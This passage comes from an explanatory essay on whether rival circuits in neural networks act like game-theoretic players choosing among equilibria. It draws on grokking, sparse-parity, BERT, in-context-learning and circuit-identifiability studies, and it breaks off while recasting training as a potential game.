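# Do competing circuits inside neural networks behave like players selecting among equilibria?

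## Circuits, grokking and the idea of an equilibrium

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them step by step until the network's answers fit a set of examples. During training, a network can develop more than one mechanism for the same task, such as one that stores the examples and another that computes the rule behind them. Researchers call these mechanisms circuits, and often describe one displacing another as a competition. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on everyone's choices, offers an account of how a system with several possible resting states, or equilibria, ends up in one of them. Whether that account fits circuits is an open question.

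### Training on a clock with 113 hours

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, addition modulo a prime number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the prime 113. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112, divide the sum by 113 and keep the remainder. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, as on a clock with 113 hours. The team trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network receives each number as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes before 6.

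For every sum, the network produces 113 scores, called logits, one per possible answer. A standard formula turns them into probabilities. The loss measures how far these probabilities are from the right answers. Here it is the cross-entropy, which is the average over the training examples of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.7, while one that always gives the right answer 99 percent has a loss of about 0.01. Gradient descent reduces the loss. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction of steepest decrease, and repeats this thousands of times.

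Weight decay adds a charge for large parameters. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total loss as

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{x-ent}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all parameters, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\alpha$ sets how heavy the charge is. The two terms pull in opposite directions. Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up its logits makes it more confident and the cross-entropy keeps falling, but larger logits normally take larger parameters, and the charge goes up. At any minimum of the total loss these two forces balance.

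A network can reach low loss on its training examples by different methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives an example using addition modulo 5, with the training set 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table with three entries and the rule for addition modulo 5 both fit this set perfectly, but only the rule gives a reliable answer for 2 + 4.

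The rule, in the network that Nanda and colleagues took apart, turned out to be trigonometry. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. The score for a candidate answer $c$ then contains terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

each of which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when $c$ is the correct remainder. A single wave of this kind would barely do the job, because some wrong answer always scores about 0.998. The network added up waves at five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose near misses fall on different wrong answers, and only the right answer scores high on all five. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. That is fair for networks like this one and too strong in general. In a follow-up at MIT, according to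 Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, only about 40 percent of the algorithms that many trained networks arrived at belonged to a type the team could recognize.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that carries out an identifiable mechanism and contributes to the network's output. Varma and colleagues consider only circuits that run from input to logits, so that each could in principle do the whole task alone. They distinguish a memorizing circuit, which stores the training answers, from a generalizing circuit, which computes the rule and so also works on unseen sums. They compare the two by efficiency, which is how strong an output a circuit gives for a fixed parameter size. If two circuits produce the same logits, but one has a parameter norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$ of 10 and the other 20, the second incurs four times the weight decay penalty.

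### Grokking

Grokking made people talk about rival circuits. It is a sudden rise in a network's accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues reported it in *Grokking* in January 2022, having trained small transformers at OpenAI to fill in the blanks of operation tables, mostly modulo 97. According to Quanta Magazine, a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run in which the network had fitted its training data but failed on everything else. With further training, the network became accurate on unseen data too. The team named the effect after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

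Their best-known graph shows results for division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Without zero, this is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, so it is closer to the clock task than it looks. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely changed until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect around step 1,000,000. With more training data, the gap shrank and the two curves tended to rise together.

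Nanda and colleagues examined what happened inside the network during this delay. It reached full training accuracy quickly but generalized only after roughly 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. They divided training into three phases. The network memorized the training data until epoch 1,400. The circle algorithm then formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed poor. That accuracy jumped in the third phase, which lasted until about epoch 14,000, as the memorized part faded. Both mechanisms were therefore present in the same weights for thousands of epochs, and the sudden jump came late in a gradual change.

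Varma and colleagues explain the shift by efficiency. The memorizing circuit forms faster, but the generalizing circuit gives more output per unit of parameter size, so gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) review eleven proposed mechanisms, including competition between sub-networks, and conclude that no single mechanism explains the behavior. Some of the proposals are compatible with each other, but the evidence conflicts on whether grokking requires weight decay, which the efficiency explanation relies on. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any method that discourages complicated solutions). Power and colleagues, however, produced their famous division curve without weight decay, and the survey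 lists later studies on both sides.

### Players, payoffs and a stag hunt

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs. A player is a unit that controls some of the choices. Its payoff is a quantity that ranks its outcomes and depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A Nash equilibrium is an assignment of strategies in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Players need not have thoughts or intentions, and the comparison with circuits depends on this. Miękisz (2018) points out in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* that the same models cover animals and genes, with Darwinian fitness as the payoff.

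Many games have more than one equilibrium. The standard example goes back to a story in Rousseau, and Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it convenient numbers. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to go after a stag or a hare. A stag takes two. A hare takes one. The payoffs to "you" are:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
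| You hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If your partner hunts stag, you do best to hunt stag too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and if your partner hunts hare, you do best to hunt hare (3 rather than 0). Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

If your partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag pays you $4p$ on average and hunting hare pays 3 regardless, so stag is the better choice only if $p$ is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so puts $p$ at 1/2, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare and chooses hare. The hare equilibrium is therefore risk dominant, meaning that its strategy does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either option. The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, meaning that both players get more there than in the other equilibrium. If a shared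 stag paid each hunter more than 6, the threshold would drop below 1/2 and the stag equilibrium would be dominant in both senses.

Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium a system reaches equilibrium selection. One way to answer it is to let the game run. Picture a large population that meets in random pairs, with a fraction $x$ hunting stag, and let whichever strategy pays more spread. Under the most common model, the replicator dynamics, the fraction changes at the rate

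$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(4x-3)$$

This is negative below 3/4 and positive above it. In a population that starts with 70 percent stag hunters, their share falls to zero, and in one that starts with 80 percent, it rises to 100 percent. The set of starting points that lead to a given resting state is that state's basin of attraction. Hare's basin takes up three quarters of the line and stag's one quarter, so more starting points lead to the equilibrium with the lower payoff. Near the all-hare state, hunting hare has the higher payoff, so the dynamics return the population to that state. Skyrms notes that chance disturbances can move the population out of it, but that when they are small the population still spends almost all its time hunting hare, a property known as stochastic stability.

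Basins of attraction can depend on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. In *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, Golman and Page (2009) compare the replicator dynamics with a rule under which players gradually switch to whatever is currently the best reply. In symmetric games with two strategies, such as the stag hunt, both rules produce the same basins. Golman and Page also construct games with three strategies in which the two rules lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. Both equilibria are stable, but either can have a vanishingly small basin, depending on the rule. Neural networks learn by gradient descent or one of its variants, so results about stag hunt players who imitate one another do not automatically apply to them.

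Hunters also choose between two options, while a circuit can vary in strength by small amounts. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so the equilibrium that fits networks is a local one. In a local equilibrium, no player can gain by slightly changing its own choice while the others stay fixed, though a much better state may exist further away.

### Five claims inside one question

Several papers apply game theory to neural networks, but they define the players differently. *Neural networks and games* (2026) proves an exact match between symmetric Hopfield networks, an early model of memory, and a class of potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain. Its players are single neurons switching on and off in a network whose weights are already fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens to circuits during training. *Pruning as a Game* (2025) is closer to that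 case. It treats groups of parameters as players that drop out when their contribution no longer outweighs the penalty for staying active, and in its account the equilibrium reached depends on initialization and the path of training. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) objects that equilibrium is too strong an assumption for training, which it describes as more like selection and extinction than convergence to a fixed state.

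Part of this disagreement comes from running several claims together. To say that circuits behave like players selecting among equilibria is to say at least five things:

1. Circuits can be told apart. Two mechanisms that share the same weights may not be two units in any useful sense, and a payoff needs an owner.

2. Each circuit has a payoff. Gradient descent works on a single loss for the whole network, so a circuit's own score has to come out of that loss by some definition, and the definition should not be arbitrary.

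3. There are several equilibria. One reason to expect them is that the circle algorithm yields nothing until the weights that read the numbers in and the weights that read the answer out fit together, much as a lone stag hunter gets nothing (though the hunters in that picture are layers, not circuits). Against this, Nanda and colleagues computed every step on the full training set, with no random sampling of examples, and their network left the memorizing state anyway. A population at the all-hare equilibrium could not have done that. In those runs memorization may have been only a slow stretch of road.

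4. Something selects among them. The candidates include the random starting weights, the speed at which each circuit forms, and noise in training. The learning rule is another: on modular addition, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the effective size of the final circuit varies across learning rules but little across random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. That could be selection among equilibria. It could also mean that each rule has a single destination of its own.

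5. The selection tells us how the trained model will behave. Two circuits that agree on every possible sum differ in nothing a user could notice, so selection matters only where the candidates come apart on inputs outside the training set. Memorizing and generalizing circuits clearly do. How far this extends beyond small arithmetic networks is much less certain. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that modular arithmetic was "a drop in the ocean" next to the tasks that AI systems perform.

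## Can a circuit be counted as a separate player?

To count as a player, a circuit must have its own parameters, because a circuit that cannot change without changing its rival has no separate choice. Its contribution to the output must also be measurable, or no part of the output can be credited to it. Finally, it must remain the same circuit throughout training, since only something that persists can gain or lose over time.

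Hunters are clearly separate players because each has their own body, but the mechanisms in a network all share one set of parameters, so researchers have to work out which parts count as units. They usually use ablation, which means switching off part of the network, by setting its activity to zero or to its average value, and recording how the output changes. The opposite test keeps that part and switches off everything else. The two tests can disagree because a part may be necessary for a behavior without being able to produce it alone.

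### Six or eight neurons out of a thousand

The clearest example of circuits with separate parameters comes from a task called sparse parity. The input is a row of 40 values, each either +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The three positions are fixed, and the network has to learn them from examples. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 such rows. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 40 inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive. The network's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Each neuron therefore has 42 parameters (40 incoming weights, the constant and one outgoing weight) that no other neuron uses, so any group of neurons has parameters of its own.

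To see which neurons were responsible when their network grokked, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with those whose incoming weights were smallest, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. The remaining set shrank by orders of magnitude at the moment of grokking, and at the end of five runs it held 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. These sizes match a standard construction, which uses one neuron for each of the eight possible combinations of three values, and a variant the researchers derived that needs only six. They suspect that the network builds one or the other. A four-neuron solution also exists, but it did not appear in any run.

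They then followed these few neurons back through training. Until shortly before grokking, their average norm was about the same as that of the remaining neurons, or of a random group of the same size. Then it grew rapidly while the norms of the other neurons slowly decayed. These few neurons came to reproduce the whole network's predictions on unseen examples by themselves, and the rest of the network became worse at doing so.

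The small group meets all three conditions, though only in hindsight. Merrill and colleagues identified it at the end of training, and for most of the run its norm would not have distinguished it from a random group. The competing group is harder to describe because it consists of whatever neurons are left over, and the mechanism that dominates before grokking may not be a pure memorizer. In a transformer that the team trained on an addition table, accuracy on unseen sums was above chance well before grokking. It matched the share of unseen sums that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result, so the network had probably already learned that a + b equals b + a. The team thinks that the growth of the few neurons in the parity study probably caused the takeover, but they did not suppress that growth to see whether the other neurons would have remained dominant.

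### Nine attention heads that every solution needs

Few networks divide this neatly into separate circuits. Even in modular addition, the generalizing and memorizing parts use the same weights. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for rival subnetworks in BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on one task, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words often works on this task, but it fails on HANS, a test set with pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

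During fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples leveled off early, while its accuracy on the trick sentences rose much later. This resembles grokking and raised the question of whether a shortcut circuit and a general one were competing inside it too.

BERT has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block in each layer, which processes each position separately. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for subsets of heads and blocks that kept the model's predictions nearly unchanged when they replaced the activity of everything else with its average. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds. With half of the components removed, every subnetwork scored within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on one type of trick sentence ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent. The subnetworks also had different strengths.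 One scored 41.4 percent on sentences with subject and object swapped and 18.0 percent on a type with an "if" clause, while another scored 19.5 percent on the first type and 50.2 percent on the second.

So far this looks like many rival solutions in one set of weights. The competing subnetworks hypothesis, which Bhaskar and colleagues adopted from the parity study, also predicts that these solutions occupy different parts of the network and that the network's effective size falls when it starts to generalize, as it did when six or eight neurons came to dominate the rest.

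To test whether the solutions were disjoint, the team counted how often each head appeared in the 12 half-size subnetworks and in 12 smaller ones. The smaller ones had 70 percent of the components removed and relied almost entirely on the shortcut. Nine heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks. If the 12 smaller subnetworks had been chosen at random, they would have shared about 0.00008 heads. To test the other prediction, the team measured the model's effective size at successive stages of fine-tuning, defining it as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy stayed within 3 points of the full model's. Effective size hardly changed on ordinary examples, but it rose steeply on the trick sentences as the model began to generalize, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The subnetworks from just before that point already contained the same nine heads.

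An ablation test strengthened the case. Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, as a shortcut based on shared words requires. If these heads belonged to a shortcut circuit that competed with a general one, removing them should have improved accuracy on the trick sentences. Instead, removing a single head in layer 4 cut accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7 to 45.4 percent. Removing three of the nine cut it to 3.6 percent, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 83.3 to 80.4 percent. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore rejected the competition account. They think the model first learns a core of heads that compute simple features such as word overlap, and later generalizes by adding heads that take the core's output as input.

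This rules out the shortcut and the general solution as separate players, but other divisions remain possible. The core and the later heads each have their own parameters, and the core persists from early in fine-tuning to the end. They would be cooperating players, though, and credit is hard to divide between them because a head's contribution depends on which other heads are present. Removing the three core heads one at a time lowers performance on swapped sentences by 16, 18 and 41 points, about 76 in all, while removing them together lowers it by 83.

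The method also cannot detect two mechanisms that use the same head in different ways, because it keeps or drops whole heads. The search never removed a feed-forward block, so all the subnetworks shared those blocks. Bhaskar and colleagues found the same overall pattern in two other language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they warn that much larger models may generalize differently.

### Two strategies with one second layer

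In BERT, the later solution builds on the earlier one and keeps it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one strategy displaces another but still uses part of the same machinery. "Coopetition" is a business and game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

The network was a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. It received two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to predict the label of a third picture, the query. There were 12,800 different characters, with 20 drawings of each. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and one of the two labeled pictures always showed the same character as the query. The network could therefore either look up the label in the sequence (in-context learning)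 or memorize which label goes with each character (in-weights learning).

On ordinary sequences both strategies give the same answer. To distinguish them, the team altered the sequences in four ways:

| Test | Change to the sequence | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | The labels become 0 and 1 | Only in-context learning beats chance |
| IWL | Neither the query's character nor its label appears beforehand | Only memory beats chance |
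| CIWL | The right label appears, but next to a different character | Memory beats chance, even if it needs the label to be in view |
| Flip | The two labels trade places | A score of 1 means in-context learning dominates, 0 means memory does |

The Flip score was high early on, when in-context learning dominated, then fell to 0 by the end. The two strategies coexisted from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The strategy that prevailed was a hybrid that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the network uses memory to choose the query's label from those in the sequence. It was not pure memory, since the network almost never produced the right label when that label was missing from the sequence.

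The two strategies differ mainly in the first layer. For in-context learning, first-layer heads copy information about each picture onto the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then find the label whose copied information matches the query and copy that label to the output. This arrangement is called an induction head. Under the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself instead of the picture before it, and the second layer still matches and copies in much the same way.

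Singh and colleagues confirmed this by recombining weights from different stages of one run. When they replaced the second layer at each stage with the one from the end of training, the shift from in-context learning to the hybrid was almost unchanged. When they kept the first layer from one stage and used the second layer from each later stage, the behavior hardly changed.

### Clamping and best responses

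A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff when the other players' choices stay fixed. The closest experiment in a network is to clamp (freeze the weights of) one part and train the other. Singh and colleagues did this with the second layer and the output weights.

Each training sequence paired characters and labels afresh, so memorizing the pairs was useless and only in-context learning could succeed. A network that started from random weights got stuck on a long plateau. A network whose second layer was fixed at the weights from the end of an ordinary run learned quickly, even though those weights had been used for the hybrid strategy.

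However, the ordinary run had passed through a period of in-context learning, which might have shaped the second layer. In a stricter version, the team took the clamped weights from a run on data that only the hybrid could solve. Only weights taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into that run allowed the rest of the network to develop in-context learning. The team suggests that later weights had become too specialized for the hybrid.

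With the data held fixed, the first layer learned to copy from context when paired with some second layers but not others. The value of a choice in one part of the network therefore depended on the state of another part, as the value of hunting stag depends on what the partner does. But the experiment is a limited measure of best responses. Gradient descent makes small improvements from one starting point, so the first layer could fail to learn even if a good response existed. The new data also changed the payoff by making the hybrid worthless. Finally, the experiment separates the network by layer, although the competition is between strategies.

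Some of the team's other runs used the ordinary data, on which both strategies work. In one, they prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position. In-context learning never appeared, and the hybrid developed on roughly its usual schedule. It therefore seems that in-context learning benefits from a second layer that is developing toward the hybrid, but that the hybrid can develop without in-context learning. When they moved networks trained only on the hybrid's data to ordinary data, in-context learning appeared briefly if the move came early and not at all if it came late.

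The team also identified the three first-layer heads that in-context learning relied on, then started a new run from the same initial weights with those heads switched off from the start. In-context learning still emerged, slightly later. The same role persists across the two runs, but different heads can fill it, so the circuit has a weaker kind of identity than the neurons in the parity network.

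### A toy loss with shared parts

Singh and colleagues condensed these interactions into a small model. It has four vectors (lists of numbers), $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Each has a target value, marked with a star, and gradient descent adjusts all four to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu_1\right)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

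The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the table of all products that take one entry from each vector, so a mechanism works only when all three of its vectors fit together. In-context learning requires $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hybrid requires $d$, $b$ and $c$. The vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer, and progress on them helps both mechanisms. The vectors $a$ and $d$ represent the two possible roles of the first layer. The last term, with weight $\alpha$, represents the competition between these roles and vanishes only if $a$ or $d$ is zero.

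The loss multiplies the two errors, so one perfect mechanism would be enough to bring it to zero. But the offset $\mu_1$ keeps the in-context factor above zero, so only the hybrid can bring the whole loss to zero in the long run. To make the hybrid slower to learn, the simulation used 160 entries for $d$ and 20 for each of the other vectors. With $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.1, it reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning, with $a$ first approaching its target and then shrinking back to zero as $d$ grew.

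A simplified version shows what the offset does. Suppose $b$ and $c$ are clamped at their targets, let $s$ and $t$ be the fractions of $a^*$ and $d^*$ that are in place, and scale all sizes to 1. The loss is then

$$\left((1-s)^2+\mu_1\right)(1-t)^2+\alpha s^2t^2$$

When in-context learning is complete, $s=1$. With $\mu_1=\alpha=0.1$, the value of $t$ that then minimizes the loss is 0.5. The best reply to $t=0.5$ is $s=0.91$, the best reply to that is $t=0.57$, and the replies continue until they reach the hybrid, at $s=0$ and $t=1$. In-context learning is therefore not an equilibrium under these settings. If $\mu_1=0$, the best reply to $s=1$ is $t=0$ and the best reply to $t=0$ is $s=1$, so in-context learning can last, and so can the hybrid. In the team's simulations of the full model without the offset, the faster mechanism won and persisted.

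This suggested that in-context learning could be made to last in the real network by finding and removing whatever makes it slightly worse than the hybrid. In the original data, in-context learning has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, while the hybrid links the query to a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues changed the data so that the sequence contained the exact drawing used as the query, and in-context learning then emerged and persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, where the Flip score approached 1 and did not appear to be falling. However, in-context learning fades so slowly at that size that it had not fully disappeared in the comparison run either.

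The part of the network that two mechanisms share varies from task to task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With an intermediate number of processes, the network first learned a general method, which estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself, and later learned to recognize and recall the individual processes. Both circuits use a first layer that attends to the previous state, but they differ in the second layer. In the network of Singh and colleagues, the circuits shared the second layer and differed in the first.

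### How many ways there are to draw the line

All of these studies assume there is a fact about which parts make up a circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR without error. Each subnetwork had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

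Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of valid readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer parts idle. Some of the extra readings are harmless, since a working circuit plus one idle neuron counts as a second circuit. But the readings often differ on which logical steps the network performs, and then they also differ on which circuits are the players.

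The same thing happens in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of words that had already occurred once in the prompt. An automatic method went through the connections one at a time, removing those that barely affected the output, and the remaining connections formed the circuit. In the largest model, three circuits extracted under the same conditions shared only 21 to 27 percent of their connections, but they performed equally well, even on each other's test data.

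Makou and colleagues conclude that such methods pick one of many interchangeable circuits. These circuits differ mostly because of which redundant connections the method happened to remove first. The team found a more stable core by repeating the extraction with words of different frequency, in five conditions altogether, and keeping only the connections that appeared in at least three. In the four larger models, this core closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all five conditions and the full circuit.

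Measuring what neurons contribute may not identify a single circuit either. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer, Scar, a model can reach only by first identifying Simba. In three small language models, replacing the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity on the simpler question about Simba usually changed the preferred answer to Simba. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the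 cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the data.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent. Giving the same neurons the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular city. Whether they count as contributing to the answer therefore depends on which values the experimenter substitutes for theirs.

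Separate circuits can still exist. Makou and colleagues also built a task in which the network must copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorized table after another. Of ten small transformers, seven learned both rules. In six of those, switching off the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not table lookup, and switching off the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent, and circuits for different rules by 21 percent, not far above the 14 percent expected from their sizes alone. Stronger evidence of separation is that the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

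This transfer test is a better criterion for a player than structural overlap because it ignores differences that don't affect the output. The two rules pass it, but they hardly compete. Each cue requires a different rule, so the network needs both, and neither gains by displacing the other. Mechanisms that compete for the same examples are more likely to end up sharing parts, as they did in Singh and colleagues' network.

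Circuits that share neurons or heads may still use them differently. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) define circuits by directions in the space of weights. Each direction is a fixed pattern of change across many weights, and a single number gives its strength. They studied a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, on a task that allows both in-context learning and memorized associations. Four directions accounted for most of what the network learned. Three form an induction head, and the fourth stores the memorized associations. One of the three lies in the same output matrix as the fourth, so no list of neurons or heads would separate the two circuits, but each circuit has its own directions. When the team allowed only the strengths of these four directions to change, training followed nearly the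 same course as in the unrestricted network.

That comes close to giving circuits parameters of their own, but the mathematics assumes attention layers only, a simplified form of the weights, and data in which words are interchangeable apart from their fixed pairings. The team proved that a network that starts in this subspace stays there. They also observed, but did not prove, that ordinary networks move toward it.

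The approach can also show which circuits compete with each other. An induction head needs one head that looks back to the previous position and another, in a later layer, that does the matching. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can therefore form three such circuits, using layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed. The outcome switched abruptly between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others, but gradually between the two that begin in layer 1. They infer that these two support each other, since both need layer 1 to look back. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it uses the same layers for different jobs.

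## What payoff gradient descent gives each circuit

The simplest choice is to give every circuit the same payoff, the negative of the total loss. Training then becomes a game in which the players' interests never conflict, so the competition between circuits needs an explanation other than conflicting interests.

### From one loss to a potential game

We can split the parameters $\theta$ into blocks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ and let player $i$ control block $i$. Each parameter must belong to exactly one block, so a layer that two circuits share must be its own player. When a network's design forces several weights to be equal, *Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) similarly lets one player control all of them.

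Now give every player the payoff $u_i(\theta)=-L(\theta)$. In gradient play, each player moves its own choice in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, treating the other choices as fixed:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial\theta_i}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}$$

Stacking these $n$ equations gives $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. This is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Players that each adjust only their own block therefore together follow the same path as the network trained as a whole.

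A game in which all players receive the same payoff is the simplest kind of potential game, a class that Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996. In a potential game there is one function $\Phi$ such that, whenever a single player changes its choice from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i'$,

$$u_i(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})-u_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})=\Phi(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})-\Phi(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})$$

Here $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the choices of all the other players. With a common payoff, $\Phi$ is simply $-L$.

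It follows that gradient flow cannot cycle. Along the path, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\nabla L\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

so it falls until the gradient is zero. To return to an earlier state, the network would have to return to an earlier, higher loss. Three circuits therefore can't displace one another in an endless rock-paper-scissors rotation. A circuit may still rise and then fall once, as in-context learning did in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, because the rest of the network has changed in the meantime.

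Actual training takes steps of finite size, which weakens the guarantee. For $L=x^2$ the gradient is $2x$, and a step size of 1 moves $x$ to $x-2x=-x$, then back, forever. Any smaller step size makes $x$ shrink toward zero. Training on random batches of examples can also raise the total loss for a while, since each step uses the gradient of the loss on only a few examples.

The derivation works for any division of the parameters, whether into circuits, layers, single weights or random blocks. So the fact that training is a potential game is not evidence that circuits are the right players.

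### Two payoffs, one training run

Under the common payoff, every circuit pays for everyone's weight decay. It may seem more natural for each circuit to share the benefit of accurate predictions but pay only for its own parameters:

$$v_i(\theta)=-L_{\text{x-ent}}(\theta)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2$$

The two payoffs differ by

$$v_i(\theta)-u_i(\theta)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert\theta_j\rVert^2$$

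which contains none of player $i$'s own parameters. Its slope with respect to $\theta_i$ is zero, so both payoffs give player $i$ the same gradient, $-\partial L_{\text{x-ent}}/\partial\theta_i-\alpha\theta_i$. They also give it the same best responses, and the game has the same equilibria and the same potential.

Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, proves a general version of this result for games with finitely many options. Sandholm splits a game into component games, each with a set of active players whose choices affect its payoffs. The original game is a potential game exactly when the active players in each component have identical payoffs. The private-cost payoff has this structure, since all circuits are active in the prediction part and share its payoff, while only one circuit is active in each weight decay penalty.

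However, the two payoffs differ on which circuit benefits. Suppose the generalizing circuit has a parameter norm of 10, the memorizing circuit has shrunk to nothing, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the cross-entropy is 0.1. The weight decay penalty is then 0.5. Under the common payoff, both circuits get −0.6. Under the private-cost payoff, the generalizing circuit gets −0.6 and the memorizing circuit gets −0.1, so the memorizing circuit looks like a free rider. The weights and the next training step are the same in both cases, and no measurement of the training run could show which payoff is the real one. Calling a circuit a free rider, or saying that it makes a sacrifice, therefore relies on a payoff the analyst has chosen.

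The same freedom affects the stag hunt. Take the payoffs given earlier (4 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, 3 for a hare) and subtract 3 from your payoff whenever your partner hunts stag:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 1 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 0 | 3 |

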